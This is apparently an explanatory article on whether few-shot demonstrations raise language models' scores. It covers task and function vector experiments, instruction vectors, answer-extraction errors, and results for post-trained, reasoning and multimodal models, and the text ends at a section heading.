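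The harder cases are conventions that people apply but can't fully state, such as an editor's sense of house style or a moderator's line between rude and hateful. Examples are the most natural way to convey such rules, but a handful may be too few. In Krishna Kumar's experiments on one hate speech dataset, eight correctly labelled demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 66.4% to only 66.8%. The model had learned almost nothing from the examples, so a user who left them out would have seen nearly the same performance.

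## Task vectors as a test of dependence on demonstrations

Researchers who can read and change a model's internal activity can test its dependence on demonstrations more directly than by using wrong or meaningless labels. They remove the demonstrations, restore one small part of what the model had computed from them, and measure how much of the few-shot score returns. If most of it returns, the demonstrations worked mainly by producing one compact signal. An instruction might produce a similar signal, in which case users who give no examples would lose little performance.

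### One activation in place of the demonstrations

A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list layer by layer. In LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers and passes through 40 layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activation in the final layer.

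Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for which a good continuation is "Yellow". The model has to produce its answer at the last arrow, so they looked there for a summary of the demonstrations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with the demonstrations and a dummy question, such as "Plum →", in place of the real one.
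2. Run the model on this prompt and save the activation of the last arrow at a chosen layer. This is the task vector.
3. Start a new run on "Corn →" alone, with no demonstrations.
4. When the new run reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the arrow's activation with the task vector. Then let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

The dummy question matters because an activation saved from a prompt about corn might already contain the answer "yellow". A vector saved from a prompt about plums contains nothing about corn, and the second run contains no demonstrations. If the model still answers "yellow" when asked about corn, it must have applied something in the vector to a question that wasn't used to create the vector.

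Hendel and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on separate development data, which in every model was somewhere in the middle. They tested seven open base models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks with single-token answers, such as translating a word, naming a country's capital or giving the next letter of the alphabet. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, while with neither vector nor demonstrations they reached only 10 to 20%.

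Overwriting an activation could force a model to work in a way it normally wouldn't. To check for this, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector from another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector came from a task that picked the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers could still draw on the demonstrations, but the answers mostly matched the vector's task, so these layers probably rely on the arrow's activation in ordinary few-shot runs too.

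### The recovered share

Dividing the task-vector score by the few-shot score gives the vector credit for questions the model would have got right anyway. Subtracting the zero-shot score from both removes that credit. The result, the recovered share, is an informal summary of the comparison and not a figure that Hendel and colleagues report:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{vector}} - S_{\text{zero-shot}}}{S_{\text{few-shot}} - S_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

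Their results for LLaMA 13B include an easy task, naming capitals, and a hard one, giving the previous letter of the alphabet.

| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Few-shot | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% | 97% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% | 64% |
| French word to English | 25% | 54% | 72% | 62% |
| Next letter | 31% | 100% | 94% | 110% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% | 90% |

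On the capitals task, the demonstrations raised the score by 69 points and the vector raised it by 67, or 97% as much. On the previous-letter task, the demonstrations raised it by 45 points and the vector by 29, or 64% as much.

Each of these shares is imprecise. This model's task-vector and few-shot scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test questions per task. If so, and if the errors in the scores are independent, the 64% has a standard error of about 18 points. It may be low by chance, since the smaller LLaMA 7B recovered 98% on the same task. The 110% for the next letter may also be luck, because the vector would have beaten the demonstrations by only three questions out of 50.

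The recovered share is least informative when demonstrations hardly help. LLaMA 30B named the first item of a list 96% of the time with no demonstrations, 98% with the task vector and 100% with demonstrations. The vector therefore recovered 50% of the gain from demonstrations, but that gain was only four points. The small gain is the useful finding, because it shows that the model barely needs demonstrations for this task.

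### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the last token's activation over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, then added the average to GPT-J's activation while it processed a new word with no demonstrations. At the best layer, GPT-J gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. An activation contains much besides the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task itself and built their vectors from those.

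First, they recorded each head's output at the last token over many prompts in which the model did the task correctly, and took the average, $\bar a^{\,t}$ for head $a$ and task $t$. Next, they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that France might be paired with Lima, which made the model less likely to answer correctly. They ran the model on such a spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, replaced the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

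$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

They repeated this for every head and averaged the effects over many tasks. A few heads had much larger effects than the rest. GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept the top 10. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, they kept 100 of 5,120. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads $\mathcal{A}$:

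$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

They used $v_t$ by adding it to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
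| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so the few-shot score is 100% by construction. With the vector and no demonstrations, GPT-J answered 55% of these questions correctly, GPT-NeoX 54% and Llama 2 82%. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% with the vector and Llama 2 scored 74.2%.

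The shuffled demonstrations alone raised scores greatly, from 5.5% to 39.1% for GPT-J, although the pairs no longer followed the rule. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations convey the format and the kind of answer even when their labels are wrong. A function vector seems to carry the rule better than the format, since the models did best with both the vector and the shuffled examples.

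The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, so its effect is not tied to the list-like prompts that produced it. When GPT-J continued the prompt "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", the antonym appeared in the next five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

### What a high or low share means

The gap between the few-shot and zero-shot scores shows how much a model depends on demonstrations, but only relative to the zero-shot prompt used. In these experiments, that prompt doesn't indicate the task. "France →" could call for a capital, a currency or a neighbouring country, so it isn't surprising that LLaMA 13B named the capital only 17% of the time. A large gap here shows that the model needed some indication of the task, and a short instruction of the kind a user would give might have worked as well as demonstrations.

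A high recovered share means that the demonstrations can act through one compact signal. It doesn't prove that the model could already do the task and that the signal only activated the ability. The model surely already knew the capitals, because a vector made from other countries can't contain the capital of France. Hendel and colleagues also converted their vectors into the words the model most associates with them. For LLaMA 13B's French-to-English vector, the top 20 included "English" and "translate", neither of which had appeared in the prompt. But the same list contained "Mason", "gram" and "immer", and the equivalent list for Pythia 12B was mostly words such as "in", "and" and "the".

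But the vector comes from a run in which the model has read the demonstrations, so it can also contain what the model learned from them. If the demonstrations use "foo" for negative reviews, the vector may carry that new convention. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on examples of linear functions, with the coefficients drawn at random for each prompt from a continuous range. A vector saved from one run let a network predict a function's values in another run with a mean squared error of about 0.25, against about 1.2 for predictions made without knowing the function. The demonstrations themselves worked slightly better. The networks can't have stored all these functions in advance, so the vector almost certainly carried something learned from the demonstrations.

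A low share is harder to interpret. The model may still be drawing on individual demonstrations in its later layers, perhaps by finding the one most like the question, or the researchers may have picked the wrong vector. The choice of vector can change the share greatly, as Todd and colleagues found when they tried two methods on the same model, GPT-J, and the same six tasks. Adding the average of the model's whole activation raised its zero-shot score only from 5.5% to 9.5%, a recovered share of 4%. Adding the outputs of ten selected heads gave a share of 55%.

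Another reason for caution is that two networks can evidently learn equally well from examples and still have very different recovered shares. Yang and colleagues found that in deeper networks, the information about the task was spread over more layers, so no single vector captured it well. They then added a training objective that rewards a network for encoding the task in a vector at a set place. With this objective, the vector worked about as well as the demonstrations, while the network's performance with demonstrations stayed about the same.

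Researchers can also train the vector instead of extracting it from a run. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) reports that trained vectors are more accurate than extracted ones, which supports the suspicion that a low share often reflects a poor vector. But training a vector on labelled examples resembles fine-tuning, so a high score with a trained vector is weaker evidence of what the original few demonstrations contributed.

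### Whether instructions produce the same vector

If demonstrations mainly identify the task, we might expect an instruction to produce the same signal in the model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), using open Llama and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had a much larger Llama model write instructions for about 50 simple tasks, most of which Todd and colleagues had used, and kept the five best instructions for each. To find the attention heads that carry the task, they adapted Todd and colleagues' method, replacing the instruction with irrelevant text instead of shuffling the answers in the demonstrations.

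In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads that mattered most for instructions were mostly different from those that mattered most for demonstrations. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. That is still more than coincidence, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average in models of this size.

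Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which would make sense if they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. The heads that both kinds of prompt shared tended to be in later layers, where their outputs were also more alike. Different heads could therefore be extracting the task from different prompts and producing similar representations of it.

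Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models, whereas demonstration vectors worked in both. In the OLMo 2 family, whose intermediate versions are public, the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference fine-tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers). The final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Davidson and colleagues also added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose substantially, nearly to the level that the vectors gave in the post-trained versions. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect on accuracy or slightly lowered it.

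Where this transfer worked, the base model must already have been able to do the task once it had the signal. Post-training had apparently improved the step from the words of an instruction to the signal, at least for tasks as simple as these. This makes it harder to predict a chat product's behaviour from a base model's few-shot score. The score measures how well the base model infers the task from examples, while users depend largely on how well the post-trained model infers it from their wording. These two abilities seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms, so a model could be strong at one and weaker at the other.

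### Raising zero-shot scores with stored vectors

Task vectors can also be used to elicit abilities from a model. In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) built a library of vectors from prompts with 16 demonstrations each, covering 20 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They stored each vector with the layer where it had worked best on validation data. When a new question arrives without demonstrations, a small classifier compares it with the prompts in the library. If it finds a good enough match, the system adds the matching vector, at double strength, to the model's activation. Otherwise, the model answers without a vector.

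| Model | Zero-shot | With ELICIT | 16 demonstrations | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 31.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% | 51% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 28.2% | 43.7% | 53.0% | 63% |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 24.6% | 32.7% | 24.7% | not meaningful |
| Mamba (2.8 billion) | 21.7% | 34.5% | 31.3% | 133% |

The system raised average accuracy by about 12 points over zero-shot without lengthening the prompt. In the two larger models, it recovered between half and two thirds of the gain from demonstrations. One would expect lower shares than Hendel and colleagues found, because these tasks are more varied than capitals and plurals and the system has to infer the task.

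With Pythia, the demonstrations added almost nothing on average, but the vectors added eight points. If stored vectors are a permitted procedure, Pythia's few-shot score understated its best elicited score by at least eight points. Prompt length is one possible cause, since both small models had trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and Mamba's prompts with 16 demonstrations averaged 1,942.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the model giving answers in a form that the scoring rule accepts. When Wang and colleagues filled the library with mathematics vectors only, Mistral's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. Both mathematics tests are multiple-choice, one with five options per question and the other with up to ten, so random guessing would score around 15%. A model that scores 2.6% is therefore mostly failing to answer in an accepted form. The vectors clearly fixed that,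 but the new score is only about six points above guessing, so it's doubtful how much mathematical ability they brought out.

Results on tasks missing from the library are better evidence of what the model already knew. Llama 3 scored 54.2% on psychology exam questions with no demonstrations and 70.0% with vectors from other tasks. Those vectors can't have supplied facts about psychology, so the model must have known the answers to many questions it had got wrong. It scored 83.0% with 16 retrieved demonstrations, so the zero-shot score, rather than the few-shot one, badly understated its knowledge. Vectors from other tasks can also lower scores. They reduced Llama 3's score from 72.0% to 63.4% on judging whether English sentences are grammatical.

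### Tasks that don't fit into one vector

The high shares come from tasks with a single short rule. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, asked what a vector can't carry. They propose that an inserted vector works like one demonstration, made by blending the original ones. In the simplified transformers they analyse, the model uses demonstrations to estimate a matrix $W$ that turns inputs into outputs. One blended demonstration, with input $x$ and output $y$, gives a matrix of the form

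$$W = y\,x^{\top}$$

This matrix turns any input into a multiple of $y$. Suppose the task runs in both directions, such as swapping the case of letters, so that $a$ becomes $b$ and $b$ becomes $a$. Then $Wa = b$ and $Wb = a$. Since both results are multiples of $y$, they are multiples of each other, say $b = ca$. Substituting gives $a = Wb = cWa = cb = c^2a$, so $c$ is either 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore perform a two-way task only if the task copies the input or negates it.

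This proof covers networks much simpler than a language model. If its one-layer version held for real models, they could not use a task vector to name a different capital for each country, which they do well. The prediction therefore needed checking on a real model, and Dong and colleagues tested it on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

| Two-way task | Few-shot | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% | 55% |
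| Verb and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Adjective and its opposite | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |

The letter task is the clearest example. A vector for turning lower case into upper case scored 91%, and one for the reverse scored 99%. When the demonstrations mixed the two directions, the vector usually produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time, although the model made no mistakes when the demonstrations were in its prompt. As predicted, accuracy fell much less for copying and opposites. The two-way translation task is less informative, because the few-shot score also fell, from over 80% in each single direction to 54% in the mixture.

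In a separate test with Llama 13B, Dong and colleagues compared a task vector with small numbers of demonstrations. Across five groups of tasks, the vector averaged 72.3%, close to the 72.9% for two demonstrations and well below the 81.5% for four. One vector was more useful than one demonstration, which fits their proposal only loosely, but it didn't replace a full set. Keeping a few demonstrations and inserting a separate vector at every arrow worked better, raising the average with four demonstrations from 81.5% to 85.6%. The inserted vectors came from other prompts with ten demonstrations each, so the model also had information from many more examples.

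Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on tasks much closer to what people ask a chat product to do. They started from a public collection of instructions, such as rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole, and had language models write 30 input-output pairs for each of 3,096 tasks. They took the vectors from Llama-3-8B with seven demonstrations in the prompt. Because many of the tasks have no single right answer, another model scored each answer from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness.

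Even at the best layer, vectors scored below 3 on average for correctness. They beat the zero-shot prompt but fell well short of the demonstrations, and they consistently scored higher for format than for correctness. A vector was enough for some tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, labelling "World Cup football results" as sports, and turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." On others it did nothing useful. For example, the model labelled every word of "We love to travel in the summer" with its part of speech when given demonstrations, but just repeated the sentence when given the vector.

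Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks consist of several steps and that the model forms a separate vector for each. They tested this on car advertisements, from which the model had to extract the colour, the city and the car's model name in a fixed format. Inserting one vector at the start of the answer barely changed the probabilities of the right tokens. When they instead inserted, at each step, the activation from the matching place in a demonstration's answer, the average probabilities of the six tokens they measured rose to between 42% and 93%. This shows that the model had the information it needed, spread across several activations.

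Users often ask for compound tasks like these, so the 90% average for LLaMA 13B is a poor guide to how much of a few-shot score a model would keep without examples in ordinary use. The low scores also don't show that the examples are indispensable, because the zero-shot prompts contained no instruction, and a written instruction to label each word with its part of speech might have been enough.

A vector may also raise the score even if it carries a different task from the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations move each month forward by one, so that March becomes April, but the vector only carries "name a neighbouring month". Given March, the model will say April half the time and February the other half. If it scores 0% without the vector and 100% with demonstrations, the recovered share is 50%, which looks like a weak version of the right task. Repeating the extraction may not expose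 the error, because it may produce the same wrong vector every time. Averaging over several month-shifting tasks hides it further. Evaluators can catch it by reading the wrong answers, as Dong and colleagues did with the letters, and counting how many another simple rule would explain.

### Access to the weights

All of these methods require reading a model's activations and changing them during a run. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text and sometimes token probabilities. Outsiders therefore can't measure a recovered share for the closed models behind many chat products, though the developers could. Outsiders can still ask a closed model the same questions with demonstrations, with a written instruction and with neither, and compare the scores. The language models in these experiments have at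 most 70 billion parameters, and most are base models, so applying the results to a large deployed model takes some guesswork.

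## Whether demonstrations still help current models

Since 2025, several groups have compared post-trained models' scores on the same questions with and without demonstrations, with mixed results. On one set of arithmetic problems, demonstrations raised one model's score by 13 points and lowered another's by nearly 10.

When demonstrations lower a model's score, people who use the model without them will probably get better results than the few-shot score suggests. Whether demonstrations help or hurt seems to depend on whether the model is post-trained, whether it reasons before answering, how unfamiliar the task is, and whether the style of the examples suits the model.

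### School arithmetic with and without examples

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three open models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral is a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are general-purpose. The simplest prompt contained only the problem. The few-shot prompts added between 1 and 16 problems with worked solutions, picked at random from GSM8K's training set. The researchers averaged the scores over ten random seeds.

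They also tried starting the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", and using examples whose solutions the model had written itself, keeping only the solutions that reached the right answer. The few-shot figures below are each model's best result with any number of examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem, reply started with "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
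| Examples with GSM8K's solutions | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples with the model's own solutions | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Examples with its own step-by-step solutions | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral scored nearly ten points lower with GSM8K's examples than with no examples. With its own solutions as examples, it scored almost as well as with none. Both sets of examples used problems from the same training set and had correct answers, so most of the loss probably came from how the GSM8K solutions were written. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show a model that it should work in steps, but they also lead it to imitate someone else's style and format. Mathstral already works in steps, so the examples distract it without helping much.

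Llama gained 13 points from the same kind of examples, because it often doesn't work in steps when given only the problem. In one problem, nine litres of a drink that is two-thirds water are mixed with fifteen litres of another that is three-fifths water, and the task is to find how much water the mixture contains. The answer is 6 + 9 = 15 litres. Llama began its reply with "16 liters", then correctly calculated 15, but finally returned to 16. Starting its reply with "Let's think step by step" raised its overall score as much as the examples did.

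Llama's few-shot score of 80% therefore overstates how well it does when a user pastes in only the problem, but is about right when the user gets it to reason first. Mathstral's few-shot score understates how well it does in both cases.

Qwen's result is less clear. Pushkin and colleagues write that it scored at most 83.4% with GSM8K's examples, five points below its score when given the problem alone. But their results also include the 87.6% in the table, which comes from a different method of extracting the answer. With that score, the gap is only one point, or about 13 of the 1,319 test problems.

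### Right answers in the wrong format

Pushkin and colleagues extracted answers in two ways. One was a rule that looked for four hash signs followed by a number, the format of GSM8K's own solutions. The other was to ask the model to state its final answer as a single number. They applied both methods to the same written solutions, so any difference between the two scores comes from extraction. These are Qwen's results:

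| Examples | Score by rule | Replies with no valid answer | Score when asked for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

With one example, Qwen solved most of the problems but almost never wrote the answer in the form the rule required. A score by rule is the product of two quantities:

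$$S = r \times a$$

Here $r$ is the share of replies from which the rule extracts a valid answer, and $a$ is the accuracy of those answers. With one example, $r$ is 3.5% and $a$ is 3.0/3.5, or about 86%. With 16 examples, $r$ is 95.4% and $a$ is 85%. Qwen learned from the examples to write four hash signs, not to do arithmetic better, though the scores by rule alone would suggest a large improvement in arithmetic.

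An instruction about the answer format can fix this. With one example, adding such an instruction raised Qwen's score by rule from 3.0% to 83.3%. Its score by the other method fell from 86.9% to 83.4%, so following the format seems to have made the model slightly worse at the arithmetic.

The examples made Mathstral's solutions worse, so formatting can't explain its loss in the same way. With eight examples and the instruction, fewer than 1% of its replies lacked a valid answer, but it still scored only about 74%.

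Extraction errors can also make zero-shot scores too low. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found such an error in how two open-source evaluation packages, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, scored GSM8K. The packages took the last number in a reply as the answer, so they could miss an answer placed inside a box command from the typesetting language LaTeX. Models without demonstrations often used this command, as Cheng and colleagues' prompt told them to. The models seemed to do better with examples than without until Cheng and colleagues extracted the number from the box, after which the zero-shot scores were the highest.

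That first comparison was uneven because Cheng and colleagues had corrected only the zero-shot scores. When they corrected all the scores in later experiments, the stronger models still gained little or nothing from examples. The uncorrected results also show what the examples had been doing. The examples still helped when Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and solutions in them with "xxx" but kept the words "So the answer is". When they replaced those words too, the scores fell back to the zero-shot level.

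Published tables can make it hard to tell whether a model has lost the ability to do a task or has only stopped answering in the expected format. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five post-trained models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. Every prompt included an instruction to reply with only the topic name. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned articles, and weights each topic equally.

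| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

One news article can't have taught the smallest Llama model to recognise four topics, so its jump from 0.53 to 0.86 must come from something simpler, such as using the expected labels. The falls are harder to explain. Dwivedi and Soni had already corrected a fault in their extraction rule that, by their account, had deflated Llama 3.3's scores by "up to 206%". A score can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that one corrected score was about three times the original. They also cut off every reply after 20 tokens, so a model that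 explained itself first could be cut off before it named a topic.

Another possible explanation for Llama 3.3's lowest score is that it repeated labels from its prompt, as Zhao and colleagues found GPT-3 tended to do. A prompt with two examples shows at most two of the four topics. This would fit the partial recovery at five examples, when all four topics can appear, but it wouldn't explain why Llama 4 Scout did better with two examples than with one or five. Because the study used a single dataset and 200 articles, it is better evidence that the effect of examples varies between models than of any particular pattern.

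### Post-training and stronger models

Older and weaker models still benefit from worked examples even when the scoring is sound. Cheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They told every model to reason step by step, so any gain from examples was in addition to the effect of that instruction. Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B model and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 all improved clearly with eight examples. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best with none. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether examples help, since the small Qwen2.5 model needed them less than the older Qwen 7B did.

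For the stronger models, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing the examples, including picking those most similar to the question. Scores were mostly at or below the zero-shot score, and the occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, which are more capable models, generally worked better than the standard ones. They beat the zero-shot prompt in at least one case, but didn't do so consistently.

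Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, and in support of this, replacing half the words in them with "XXX" usually did little harm. But their error counts suggest that the examples do affect the answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding the examples therefore corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91. The model always chose its most probable next token, so if it had ignored the examples completely, the errors should have been the same. A model's average score can stay the same even when examples greatly change which questions it gets right.

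Post-training seems to have a similar effect on models that handle images. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on nine kinds of task, such as counting objects or putting events in order, with zero, four or eight examples. Instruction-tuned models did well without examples. Adding examples helped them very little and made some slightly worse. Models without instruction tuning gained much more, in some cases over ten points. This fits the idea that demonstrations help a base model identify a task that a post-trained model can identify from the request.

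Choosing examples similar to the question made no consistent difference. Adding written reasoning to the examples lowered the scores of all the models tested, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had written that reasoning. Reasoning in its own style evidently didn't protect it here as Mathstral's did in arithmetic, perhaps because long explanations draw attention away from the image.

Even among post-trained models, the weaker ones tend to gain more from examples. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared text classification with no examples and with four. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically improved by 1 to 3%. For example, its chain-of-thought score on news topics rose from 86.69 to 88.06. Its gains were closer to 4% on more subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, where examples can show what the annotators counted as sarcastic. The weaker Qwen3-8B often improved by more than 10%, though its score fell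 by about 4% when sorting questions by type.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought by default, so it doesn't need examples that show it how to work in steps. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, against few-shot prompts because they degrade performance on complex tasks. The model's training makes this plausible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers collected thousands of examples of a conversational style of thinking, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance in that style. A short worked solution in the prompt may lead the model to reason in a different and less effective way.

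Results from *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in absurd versions of everyday situations, fit the warning. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without examples, but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules of the invented world. Its score could not have risen, since it started at 100%. Scores also fell among models without built-in reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, although Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to perfect.

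Demonstrations still help on some tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model classified Amazon reviews on a five-level scale, scoring 76.77% with no examples and 91.29% with 30. The line between four and five stars is a convention that even a reasoning model can't work out for itself but can learn from examples, so the few-shot score overstates what a user without examples would get.

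Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in other ways. The Llama results in Pushkin and colleagues' experiment avoid this problem, since the model and the problems stay the same. With GSM8K's examples, Llama scored 13 points higher than with the problem alone, but 1 point lower than when its reply began with "Let's think step by step". Those examples therefore gave no benefit over prompting the model to reason. Examples made from Llama's own step-by-step solutions still raised the score by 3 points, so examples in a suitable style may help a little even when the model already reasons.

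### Unfamiliar tasks

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found large gains from demonstrations in much newer models, on a puzzle that no model could have memorised. In one version, 16 fruits occupy the squares of a hidden four-by-four grid. The prompt lists a random walk of 48 to 80 fruits, each next to the one before on the grid. It then gives six pairs of fruits in which the second is two squares to the right of the first, and asks for the fruit that completes a seventh pair. Each demonstration is a complete solved puzzle with the fruits rearranged. The "zero-shot" prompt has no demonstrations, but it still includes the six solved pairs.

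Demonstrations helped substantially in a test of three closed models with little or no reasoning. Reasoning was set to "none" for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra and for Qwen3.7-Plus, and to "low" for Gemini-3.8-Flash. The models were also told to reply with just one fruit, and each reply was limited to 16 tokens. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations.

Part of the gain came from a shortcut. The six pairs and the seventh fruit use up 13 of the 16 fruits, and none of these can be the answer. Guessing among the remaining three would be right a third of the time, without any information about the grid. Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations made models more likely to choose one of the three, and they attribute much of the improvement to this. But when the closed models chose one of the three, they were also right more often with demonstrations, and well above a third of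 the time. Shuffling the random walk, which destroys the information about the grid, clearly lowered their scores.

The researchers also examined the activations of three Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these activations which fruits were neighbours on the grid. The probe worked about equally well with no demonstrations in the prompt as with 32. The models had apparently inferred much of the grid from the walk alone but were making little use of it.

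To test this, they removed the grid information from the activations and, for comparison, removed an equal amount of unrelated information. Removing the grid information did more damage relative to this comparison with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. This is a stronger form of elicitation than showing a model the answer format, because the demonstrations helped the models use information they had already computed from the same prompt.

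The experiment shows that demonstrations can still help a 2026 model a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about what users lose without them. A deployed model that could reason at length might reconstruct the grid and solve the puzzle with no demonstrations, which the study did not test. The experiment also used 32 solved puzzles as demonstrations, far more than most few-shot tests provide.

Examples don't always help on unfamiliar tasks, either. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. On one difficult set of questions, 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52.17% to 73.52%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples. A model has to be able to use the examples, and several long or image-heavy ones may hurt accuracy more than they help.

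### The prompts in developers' reports

According to Pushkin and colleagues, the official 2024 reports on Mathstral and Qwen2.5 used few-shot prompts with worked solutions. Mathstral's published score on GSM8K was 77.1%. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce that score with examples, and they got a score nearly seven points higher than the published one when they gave the model only the problem. Such a published score can also make new prompting methods look better than they are, because someone who compared a new method with it could report a gain of almost seven points just by leaving out the examples.

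Reports from 2026 follow different practices. DeepSeek no longer lists demonstrations for its post-trained model, while the Apertus 1.5 report still uses five for MMLU-Pro. Readers would need a second run without those five to tell whether they raise or lower the score.

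## How much more fine-tuning, longer prompts and better harnesses draw out

Few-shot prompting takes little effort, but other methods often get better results from the same model. Testers can fine-tune it, put hundreds of demonstrations in its prompt, or improve the software around it. The improvement shows how far a few-shot score falls below the best elicited score only if the model and the available examples stay the same, and many published comparisons change one or both.

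### Fine-tuning and prompting with the same examples

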